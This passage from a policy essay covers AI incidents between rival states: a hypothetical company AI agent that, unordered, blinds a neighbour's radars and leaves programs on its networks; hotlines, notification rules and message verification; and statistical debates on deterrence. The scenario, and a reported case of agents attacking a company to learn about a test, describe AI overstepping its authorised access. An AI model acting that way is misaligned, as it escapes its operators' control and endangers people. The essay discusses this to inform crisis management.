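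In the radar case, suppose an alarm wakes the company's engineers at 3 am. By 4 am they have found the agent and switched it off, and by 4.30 they have reached the right person at the defence ministry. The ministry can send the neighbour a message before 5 am if it is willing to say that it does not know the cause yet. If it waits until it knows the cause, the neighbour may not hear from it for days.

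The engineers should copy the agent's records before restarting anything. Sun Chenghao, a Tsinghua scholar who replied to Sisson, recommends that militaries keep logs that sort AI failures by type and record where a system's decisions differ sharply from what its users expected. These logs would help investigators tell a flaw in the model from outside interference, but only if the agent cannot alter them.

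The intrusion may continue after the agent is switched off, because the agent may have left programs running on the neighbour's machines. The neighbour has to look for them, and will find them sooner if the small state says which accounts and addresses the agent used.

### Deciding whether to wait

At 4.30 am some of the neighbour's generals want to destroy the missiles on the cliffs before they can fire. Suppose that waiting another hour would cost the neighbour 10 units if the attack is real, and that striking would cost it 90 if there is no attack. If a is the chance that the attack is real, waiting is better as long as

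10a < 90(1 − a),

which means as long as a is below 90 per cent.

Waiting does little harm only if the neighbour has other radars to switch on. If it has none, an hour's delay might also lead to a loss of 90, in which case the neighbour should strike once it thinks a real attack is more likely than not. The small state therefore benefits if its neighbour has backup radars.

The neighbour can also look for other signs of an attack. Before a raid it would expect to see ships leaving harbour and missile crews at work, and so far it has seen neither. If the small state puts its forces on alert because it fears retaliation, the neighbour will see the signs it expects before an attack. Perroots avoided that mistake during Able Archer 83.

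Software may respond to an incident before any general does. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai warns that one country's defensive AI might react automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other country might mistake the reaction for an attack and retaliate. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes his proposals alongside newer ones by Sisson. For nuclear forces, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) suggests technical talks on automated "firebreaks" to block AI-enabled actions that lead towards nuclear escalation. A simpler rule might be enough in the radar case. Defensive software could disconnect a machine on its own network, but a person would have to approve anything it did on someone else's.

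### What the pledges on human control cover

If the small state had promised to keep people in control, the neighbour would have some reason to doubt that a machine acted alone. Presidents Biden and Xi made the best-known promise of this kind, about nuclear weapons, in Lima in November 2024. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025), by the retired general who set up the Pentagon's AI centre, treats the agreement as a sign of growing international consensus.

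But RSIS's *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that the agreement covers only the decision to use the weapons, not the use of AI elsewhere in the systems that command them. An agent that blinded an early-warning radar would not violate the agreement.

In November 2026, after President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a broader understanding. The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026) quotes him telling CNBC that the two had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" in which AI plays a part, and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also carried his account. No written statement released after the talks contains this understanding. In China's account, the two countries should keep AI under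 human control, which is less specific about armed forces.

Without a text, neither government can easily hold the other to what Bessent described. "Involved" is also a weak word, since an officer who approves 200 of a computer's suggestions an hour counts as involved in each one. Sun complains that the person in such systems often has only a formal or symbolic role, and argues that governments should be able to show that human control is real.

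Jiang wants the United States and China to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control" so that they cannot use the same phrase to justify different degrees of autonomy. Outsiders can barely tell what the phrase means in practice. SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, had to supplement official sources with technical, media and industry reports when it compared the use of AI around Chinese, Indian and American nuclear weapons.

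Some newer proposals would apply more directly to the radar case. Sisson argues that only people should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI from attacking nuclear command systems autonomously, and would also add protections for energy, finance and health care. Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, suggests that the two countries promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems, whoever gives the order.

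Such promises could make a government less willing to admit that an agent acted on its own. If the small state has promised that only people will start cyberattacks, telling the neighbour that an agent started this one means admitting to a broken promise. The state may prefer to say nothing and hope that nobody traces the agent. Such promises should therefore also set out what a government must do when it loses control of an agent.

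### Lines that worked and a line that nobody answered

The superpowers wrote such a rule for nuclear accidents in 1971, when they promised to tell each other at once about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. They also promised to report signs of interference with their missile-warning systems if these could create such a risk. With small changes, the same text would cover an AI agent in a radar network.

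The United States and the Soviet Union set up the Moscow hotline in 1963 so that they could send each other messages quickly in a crisis. During the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev's letter proposing a settlement had taken about half a day to reach Kennedy. The hotline began as a teleprinter link, and the red telephone exists only in films. Each side wrote in its own language, and operators tested the link every hour.

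In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked the Liberty, an American intelligence ship that Israel said it had mistaken for an Egyptian vessel. American aircraft took off to help. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow where they were going and why, so that the Soviets would not think the United States was joining the war. The Soviets could check this explanation by watching what the aircraft did.

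In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers to exchange notices of events such as missile launches. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, notes that people often suggest these centres, which operate around the clock, as a model for a channel on AI incidents. They have remained somewhat useful even in very bad times. In November 2024, while the United States was arming Ukraine against Russia, Russia used this channel to warn the United States shortly before firing a new type of ballistic missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro.

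The American and Chinese armed forces have held regular talks about dangerous encounters at sea and in the air since signing the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in 1998. The talks did not prevent a Chinese fighter and an American spy plane from colliding in 2001. Beijing suspended them in 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they resumed in 2024. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, still consider them a useful model. They conclude that Washington and Beijing can keep such talks going if the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit.

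Regularly scheduled talks between officers are easier to sustain than a telephone call in a crisis. On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin then asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, but Beijing refused, although the equipment for a call was in place. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by AsiaOne, says Chinese officials do not want to talk to the Americans until their top leaders have decided on a response, which "may take days if not longer".

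A missile launch notice avoids much of this difficulty because it follows a standard form and the officer who sends it does not have to negotiate. An AI channel could work the same way. Each government would decide in peacetime which facts a duty officer may send and receive without approval, and leave everything else to its leaders.

### The channel announced in September

On 20 September 2026, after talks in New York with Vice Premier He Lifeng, Bessent said the United States had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. China's state news agency mentioned only issues "relating to AI" (Sedensky 2026, *Bessent*, Associated Press). After Trump and Xi met at the White House later that week, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents.

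The American announcement calls AI "super intelligence". Trump dislikes the name AI, and on 29 September he ordered federal agencies to use the new term. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) refers to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese text refers to an AI dialogue. The American term covers any AI, but Hendrycks and colleagues use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability. If an American officer reports a "super intelligence incident" involving a faulty testing program, a Chinese counterpart might think the Americans have lost control of something much more powerful. The two governments should agree on a translation before an incident occurs.

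There is no public evidence that the channel works yet. In remarks released on 11 November, Bessent did not give a starting date or say how officials would handle an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Six days later, EconoTimes reported that public documents still included nothing on who would staff the channel, which incidents to report or what to do after an alert. It cited Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared answers to these questions, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack.

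It is also unclear how the armed forces would take part. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry described the dialogue as part of the two countries' economic and trade consultations. On the American side, the Treasury has taken the lead. Trade officials meet often, which helps keep a dialogue going, but they cannot say what a navy is doing at a given moment.

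#### What the channel could do

Writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, Godek and Elmgren propose giving a standing dialogue four tasks: agreeing on definitions of AI risks and incidents, exchanging routine information, setting rules for notification, and reviewing incidents afterwards. Technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists would take part. Physical incidents involving military AI, such as a collision with a drone, would go through existing defence channels, including the Defense Telephone Link between the two defence ministries.

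Jiang would prefer a separate military hotline for AI incidents. One government could use it to tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The last option is useful because it is probably the only honest answer a government can give early in a crisis.

The two governments also need a threshold for urgent reports. Suppose that AI agents from each country stray into foreign systems 100 times a year, and that one of those cases involves the armed forces. If each side reports all 100 as emergencies, the officers who receive the reports will soon stop treating them as urgent. If it reports only cases that a company has fully investigated, the report of the military case may arrive too late. A better rule would be to report any intrusion into the other's military or essential systems immediately, even if it seems harmless, and put the rest in a monthly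 summary.

Kahl suggests that the two sides notify each other of military exercises that use AI, such as drone swarms, and afterwards share what they learned about safety. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, wanted American officials to brief China on the Hugging Face attack and answer questions. It cites Helen Toner, who thinks that honestly showing China what Americans are observing could influence it a great deal. Such a briefing could also help in a later crisis, because a Chinese official who had studied how hundreds of agents attacked a company to learn about a test would find it easier to believe that another agent had acted without orders.

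Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, proposes judging the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other without limiting their forces. By that standard, they could be worthwhile even though, as she points out, they include no enforcement or verification and would leave the balance of AI power unchanged. They shouldn't be expected to achieve what an arms control treaty would. Because nobody can verify the messages sent through the channel, the receiver still has to decide whether to believe them.

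### Why a rival may not believe it was an accident

A government that had ordered the attack on the radars would probably call it an accident too. In May 1960, after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, Washington announced that a weather research aircraft had strayed off course. Khrushchev then revealed that he had the pilot. In 2023 China said its balloon was a civilian airship that the wind had blown off course. American officials later thought the wind might have diverted it, but they were sure it was a spy balloon, so the false claim that it was civilian discredited the possibly true claim about the wind.

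Real accidents also happen. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan. It said nothing publicly for two days, then blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance and expressed regret. In August it dismissed three air force officers. Pakistan did not retaliate, but it was not satisfied with India's own investigation and had asked for a joint one, which India did not accept.

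AI agents make it more tempting to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident, because a government can give an agent vague instructions and disown the result. Suppose blinding its neighbour's radars is worth 20 to a dishonest state. The neighbour will impose a penalty of 50 if it thinks the attack was deliberate, but will demand only 5 in compensation if it accepts that the attack was an accident. If the excuse works 80 per cent of the time, the expected penalty is 14 (0.8 × 5 plus 0.2 × 50), so the state gains by attacking. Raising the compensation for accidents to 15 raises the expected penalty to 22, which is more than the attack is worth.

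Governments could agree to pay for the harm their countries' AI agents do, whoever was at fault. The agreement would need to charge a government less if it reports an incident before its rival discovers it, because otherwise even an honest government might keep quiet.

### The first message

At 4.40 am the small state knows enough to write. Its first message might be:

> At about 2 am an AI agent belonging to a company in our country entered one of your military networks. The prime minister, the defence minister and the head of intelligence have each confirmed that they did not order this. We do not yet know whether the agent failed or someone took control of it. The company switched it off at 4 am, but it may have left programs running on your network. A list of the accounts and addresses it used follows. Our forces are at their normal level of readiness, and we have no plans to raise it.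 Please tell us if you see any further activity. We will write again at 6 am, whether or not we have learned more.

In its message, the small state should also name an officer whom the neighbour can reach at any hour. It should not call the event an accident, because it cannot be sure of that yet. If it did, and investigators later found that a foreign intelligence service had hijacked the agent or that an officer had released it on purpose, the neighbour would doubt the next message too. It should ask for no promises, so that one of the neighbour's officers can acknowledge the message without waiting for the country's leaders.

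The neighbour first has to know the message is genuine. AI can imitate a minister's voice, and someone who wanted a war could send a false threat, or a false reassurance to cover a real attack. Kahl proposes that the United States and China agree on ways to verify text and voice messages, and promise not to imitate each other's official communications. The small state could send its message over a line that both sides test every day, and have its ambassador confirm it with a code the two governments exchanged beforehand.

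A message that really comes from the other government can still be a lie. Suppose that before a denial arrives, the neighbour thinks the act is equally likely to have been an ordered attack or something nobody ordered. A government would deny ordering it 95 per cent of the time if it had not, and 80 per cent of the time if it had. The denial alone would then raise the chance that nobody ordered the act only from 50 to 54 per cent.

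The list of accounts is much stronger evidence because it is a costly signal. It lets the neighbour remove the intruder and repair its network, which an attacker would not want before launching its missiles. If an innocent government would send an accurate list 80 per cent of the time and a guilty one 10 per cent of the time, the list raises the chance that the government is innocent from 54 to about 90 per cent.

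The small state can do this without revealing all its secrets, because the neighbour needs to know where the agent went, but not how the model works or what else the navy was testing. The company can also send a digital fingerprint of the agent's records with the first message. This is a short code that would change if anyone altered the records, and it cannot be used to read them. If the two governments later let experts from a third country read the records, the experts can check that nobody has rewritten them since 4.40 am and report only whether they contain an order to attack. A careful attacker could have prepared false records in advance, so the fingerprint is weaker evidence than the list.

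The small state should then do what it said it would. Its missile crews should stay in their barracks, where the neighbour's satellites can see that nothing is moving, and it should send the second message at 6 am even if there is no news. The neighbour's technicians can try the list. If the list is accurate and the radars work again, the generals can see for themselves that no attack is coming.

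## Judging whether deterrence worked

Suppose the neighbour's generals stand down that morning. The small state's defence minister may tell parliament that the missiles on the cliffs deterred a strike, but she would struggle to prove it. The generals may have believed the threat, or their president may never have meant to let them fire, and outsiders would see no attack in either case.

Years without an attack are weaker evidence that deterrence worked than one might expect. Suppose the small state buys a drone swarm, and that the neighbour would otherwise have a 5 per cent chance of attacking in any year. Even if the swarm makes no difference, ten years will pass without an attack about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰). An analyst who starts with even odds on whether the swarm prevents every attack or does nothing should, after ten years without an attack, be only 63 per cent sure that it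 works.

### General and immediate deterrence

In 1977 the political scientist Patrick Morgan distinguished two kinds of success, general and immediate deterrence, and Fearon (1994), in *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests*, built a model of crises around the distinction. General deterrence succeeds when a hostile state makes no threat in the first place, so it may have worked if the neighbour never gathers its ferries. Immediate deterrence applies once the hostile state has made a threat or moved its forces, and it succeeds if that state then stops. It may have worked if the neighbour gathers its ferries but sends them home after the small state mobilises.

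Beardsley and Wilkenfeld (2025) treat the outbreak of a crisis as a failure of general deterrence. They see some signs that the first stage of a crisis is the most dangerous, because neither side yet knows the other's red lines.

Researchers have mostly studied crises, because crises leave records such as ultimatums, mobilisation orders and telegrams, while successful general deterrence may leave none. This gives them an unrepresentative sample. Suppose a state has 100 rivals over a long period. Fifty never want to attack it. Thirty want to, but its defences deter them before they make any threat. The other 20 start crises; ten of them back down and ten attack.

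| Rivals counted | Did not attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Those that started a crisis | 10 of 20 | 50% |
| Those that wanted to attack | 40 of 50 | 80% |
| All of them | 90 of 100 | 90% |

The 90 per cent figure includes, as successes for deterrence, 50 rivals that had no wish to attack. The 80 per cent figure is closest to what a government wants to know, but outsiders cannot calculate it because they cannot tell the 30 rivals that held back from the 50 that were never interested.

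Now suppose the state improves its defences, and ten of the 20 rivals that would have started crises stay quiet instead. Of those ten, eight would have backed down during the crisis and two would have attacked. In the ten crises that still occur, two rivals back down and eight attack. The success rate in crises has fallen from 50 to 20 per cent, even though the number of attacks has fallen from ten to eight. A researcher who looked only at crises would conclude that the better defences had weakened deterrence.

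### The dispute over 58 crises

The best-known attempt to count deterrence successes began with *What Makes Deterrence Work?* (Huth and Russett, 1984), which examined 54 cases. Huth and Russett later revised the list to 58 crises between 1885 and 1983. In each, one state threatened another, and a third state threatened to defend the victim. They judged that deterrence had succeeded in 34 of these crises, or 59 per cent.

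Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein reviewed the same history and accepted only ten of the cases as real tests of deterrence, with at most two successes. Even the strongest success, in which the United States dissuaded Turkey from invading Cyprus in 1964, was doubtful. Huth and Russett pointed out that the United States had threatened to suspend economic aid, not to use military force.

*Selection Effects and Deterrence* (Fearon 2002) describes a dispute between two pairs of scholars who agreed on what deterrence meant but wanted different evidence of intent. Huth and Russett relied on what states did and said, such as moving troops or issuing threats. Lebow and Stein objected that troops move for many reasons, and they looked for documents and other evidence that leaders seriously meant to attack or defend. Huth and Russett recorded as deterrence successes two crises before the First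 World War in which Germany backed Austria-Hungary against Serbia and Russia. Lebow and Stein thought that Serbia had never seriously intended to fight and was hoping for diplomatic support, above all from Russia. Huth and Russett replied that Lebow and Stein had no fixed rules for judging intent, so knowing how a crisis ended could influence their reading of it.

Some crises do not end in a clear success or failure. *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence* offers a new list of cases for 1895–1985 with stricter criteria, and treats compromise as a midpoint between success and failure. The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 would still be hard to classify, since both sides had fired missiles before they agreed to stop.

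Fearon argues that better coding would not have settled the dispute. A state that expects the defender to fight will start a crisis only if it wants the prize badly. The defender's threat is then believable, but it rarely changes the outcome because the challenger has already taken it into account. A state that expects little resistance may start a crisis in the hope of an easy gain and retreat if the defender resists. Across many crises, the most believable threats therefore tend to fail most often. When Lebow and Stein discarded cases with half-hearted challengers, they kept those in which deterrence was least likely to work. Credibility does not cause these failures, and in any one crisis a more believable threat should still help.

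In July 1914 the German chancellor reportedly thought Russia was about as likely as not to fight for Serbia. Russia's military preparations soon convinced Berlin that it would, but Germany had accepted that risk from the start. In the Venezuelan dispute of 1903, Germany used warships to press Venezuela to pay its debts and expected no resistance from the United States. When President Theodore Roosevelt concentrated a large fleet in the Caribbean, Germany agreed to arbitration, although it is doubtful that he would have gone to war.

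### What the statistics show

#### Military strength

Of the 58 crises, 20 involved a minor power challenging a major one. Deterrence succeeded in 18 of those and in 16 of the other 38. (The 1994 article prints 34 instead of 38, but its totals require 38.) After 1945, defenders with nuclear weapons succeeded in 12 of 15 crises, and defenders without them succeeded in 2 of 9.

These gaps are large, but Fearon finds at most two cases in which a nuclear threat might have persuaded the challenger to stop. He thinks nuclear powers did well because rivals avoided challenging their vital interests. Only one of the 15 nuclear defenders shared a border with the state it was protecting, compared with five of the nine non-nuclear defenders. Most challengers were testing whether a great power cared about somewhere far away, and gave up when they found that it did.

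Local military strength appears to matter more to deterrence than total strength. Huth and Russett's first study linked success to a favourable local balance and to close economic and political ties with the protected state, but not to the overall strategic balance. *Extended Deterrence and the Outbreak of War* (Huth, 1988) found that deterrence was more likely to succeed when the defender could deny the attacker a quick victory and answered the attacker's moves in kind.

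Signorino and Tarar (2006), in *A Unified Theory and Test of Extended Immediate Deterrence*, reanalysed the 58 crises with a statistical model in which the attacker considers how the defender will respond. They estimated what would happen at three levels of strength, for a defender with no nuclear weapons and no alliance with the threatened state:

| Forces of the defender and the threatened state, compared with the attacker's | Attacker holds back | Attacker attacks and defender gives way | War |
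|---|---|---|---|
| Half | About 0% | 98% | 2% |
| Three-quarters | About 0% | 4% | 96% |
| One and a quarter times | 76% | About 0% | 24% |

The rows also differ in trade and arms supplies, so military strength does not explain the whole change. The middle row shows that arming a weak defender can make it willing to fight before it is strong enough to deter an attack, which makes war more likely. A small state that plans to build up its forces over ten years should therefore consider the risk of war partway through, as well as how secure it will be at the end.

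The precise percentages are not very reliable. The model matches 93 per cent of the outcomes, but it estimates 21 coefficients from 58 crises, and a model with that many coefficients for so few cases should fit well. It also includes only cases in which a crisis had already begun.

Benmelech and Monteiro (2025), in *Military Spending and War*, avoid that last problem by including quiet years in their data, which cover 161 countries over 75 years. A 12 per cent rise in a country's military spending went with a 2 per cent fall in the likelihood of conflict ten years later. Countries in the data were in conflict in 26 per cent of years, so that is a fall of about half a percentage point. The true effect may be larger, because governments also arm when they expect a war.

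Most of those conflicts were civil wars, and the country data show no clear effect on wars between states. When Benmelech and Monteiro looked at pairs of countries, they found that an 11 per cent rise in a pair's combined spending was associated with a 5.3 per cent fall in conflict ten years later. But this result is based on only 61 conflicts and depends on including indirect conflict, such as support for the other country's enemies.

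#### Alliances

Researchers have not settled whether alliances prevent attacks. In Signorino and Tarar's model, the chance that the attacker holds back falls from 76 per cent to zero if an alliance is added to the case in the bottom row of the table. They suspect a selection effect, because a rival that starts a crisis despite an alliance is probably ready to fight the ally too.

Brett Ashley Leeds and Jesse Johnson have found that defence pacts deter conflict, while Kenwick, Vasquez and Powers argue that they provoke it. In *Theory, data, and deterrence*, Leeds and Johnson reply that their result holds under many of their critics' changes to the research design. *When Do Defensive Alliances Provoke Rather than Deter?* reanalyses the data from both sides of this debate and suggests that alliances deter conflict when the two states have a recent history of conflict or alliances, and provoke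 it only when they do not. *Alliances and War*, a textbook chapter, reports a simple test on data for 1816–2014 that found no significant effect in either direction. The chapter suggests that the test was too crude, partly because it counted alliances that could never have applied to the rival in question.

#### Reputation

Backing down seems to invite new challenges. In records of 2,332 militarised incidents from 1816 to 2001, a country that had yielded without fighting the year before was more than twice as likely to face a challenge as one that had not yielded for ten years. For disputes over territory, the risk was more than 15 times as high. A change of leader made no detectable difference. Leaders may seldom mention a rival's record during a crisis because they have already taken it into account when deciding whether to start one.

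A state can also have a reputation for carrying out its threats and still not get its way. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* notes that Saddam Hussein believed the United States would act against him in 2003 and resisted anyway. Washington was trying to compel him rather than deter him, but the case shows that evidence that a target believed a threat does not prove the threat worked.

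### A test for claims about AI and compute

A claim that AI or computing power deterred someone needs support on four points:

| What must be true | Records that could show it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The rival considered an attack | Cabinet minutes, dated orders to prepare troops and later stand them down | Only routine contingency plans, with no sign that leaders discussed using them |
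| The rival knew of the capability | Intelligence reports, speeches, purchases of countermeasures | The rival learned of it only after dropping the attack |
| The capability changed the rival's estimate of success, cost or gain | Staff assessments or simulation results from before and after | The estimate did not move, or moved before the capability appeared |
| Simpler explanations fail | Records about money, weather, politics, allies and other weapons | The rival held back just as much where the capability was absent |

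Records that officials wrote for colleagues at the time are usually better evidence than later interviews. A leader who backed down has reason to say that he never meant to attack, and an official who bought an expensive system has reason to say that it worked.

Even with excellent records, it may be unclear whether deterrence caused an attacker to hold back. Captured German files confirm that Hitler's generals resisted his plan to attack France in the autumn of 1939. But bad weather also made him postpone the attack repeatedly, so historians cannot credit the whole delay to deterrence.

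#### How far the public evidence goes

The evidence on AI is strongest on the second point. China's minister of state security named Claude Mythos Preview in public, and Beijing knows about Taiwan's chips. There is no public record of China preparing an attack and then dropping it because of either. Its forces have long prepared for a war over Taiwan, but that does not show that it had decided to start one.

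The third point has little support. The reported talk of sanctions and the rival product from a Chinese company suggest that Mythos made China feel exposed, not that China expected to gain less from an attack of its own. The absence of an attack in the eight months since Anthropic's announcement adds little evidence. If the yearly chance of a particular attack was 5 per cent, there would be about a 97 per cent chance of eight months without one even if Mythos deterred nobody. An analyst who started with even odds that Mythos had deterred the attack would move only to about 51 per cent.

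Experiments show that AI could change such estimates, but they do not show that it has done so in a real crisis. The results are also mixed. Automation made a nuclear threat more believable to the British public but not to MPs, and a rival's use of AI made no observable difference in the 2023 crisis games.

American forces, nuclear weapons, China's weak economy and its doubts about its own army could also each explain more simply why it has not invaded Taiwan. It is similarly hard to show that supercomputers strengthen nuclear deterrence, because the warheads they help to maintain might deter rivals just as well if those rivals did not know about the computers. Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf show that having backup sites elsewhere was not enough to deter the attacks.

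No public case involving AI or compute therefore passes all four parts of the test. AI may still have deterred someone without the public knowing, because the evidence on the first and third parts would mostly be classified. The American government, for example, did not release its 1990 review of the Able Archer alarm until 2015.

A government can learn something about smaller incidents before the archives open. Before the small state reveals its drone swarm, its analysts could record how many times they expect the neighbour's patrol boats to enter its waters over the next year. The state could then deploy the swarm openly on the north coast and leave the south coast unchanged. If intrusions halve in the north and stay level in the south, the swarm is a plausible cause. If they halve on both coasts, something else probably changed, such as the price of fuel. If they fall in the north and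 rise by the same number in the south, the swarm has only shifted the intrusions from one coast to the other.

This would not show whether the swarm could deter an invasion, because invasions are too rare to count. To judge that, historians would need the neighbour's own estimates of its chance of success. If its planners use simulations and someone keeps the dated results, these may show how the estimates changed after the planners learned of the swarm.
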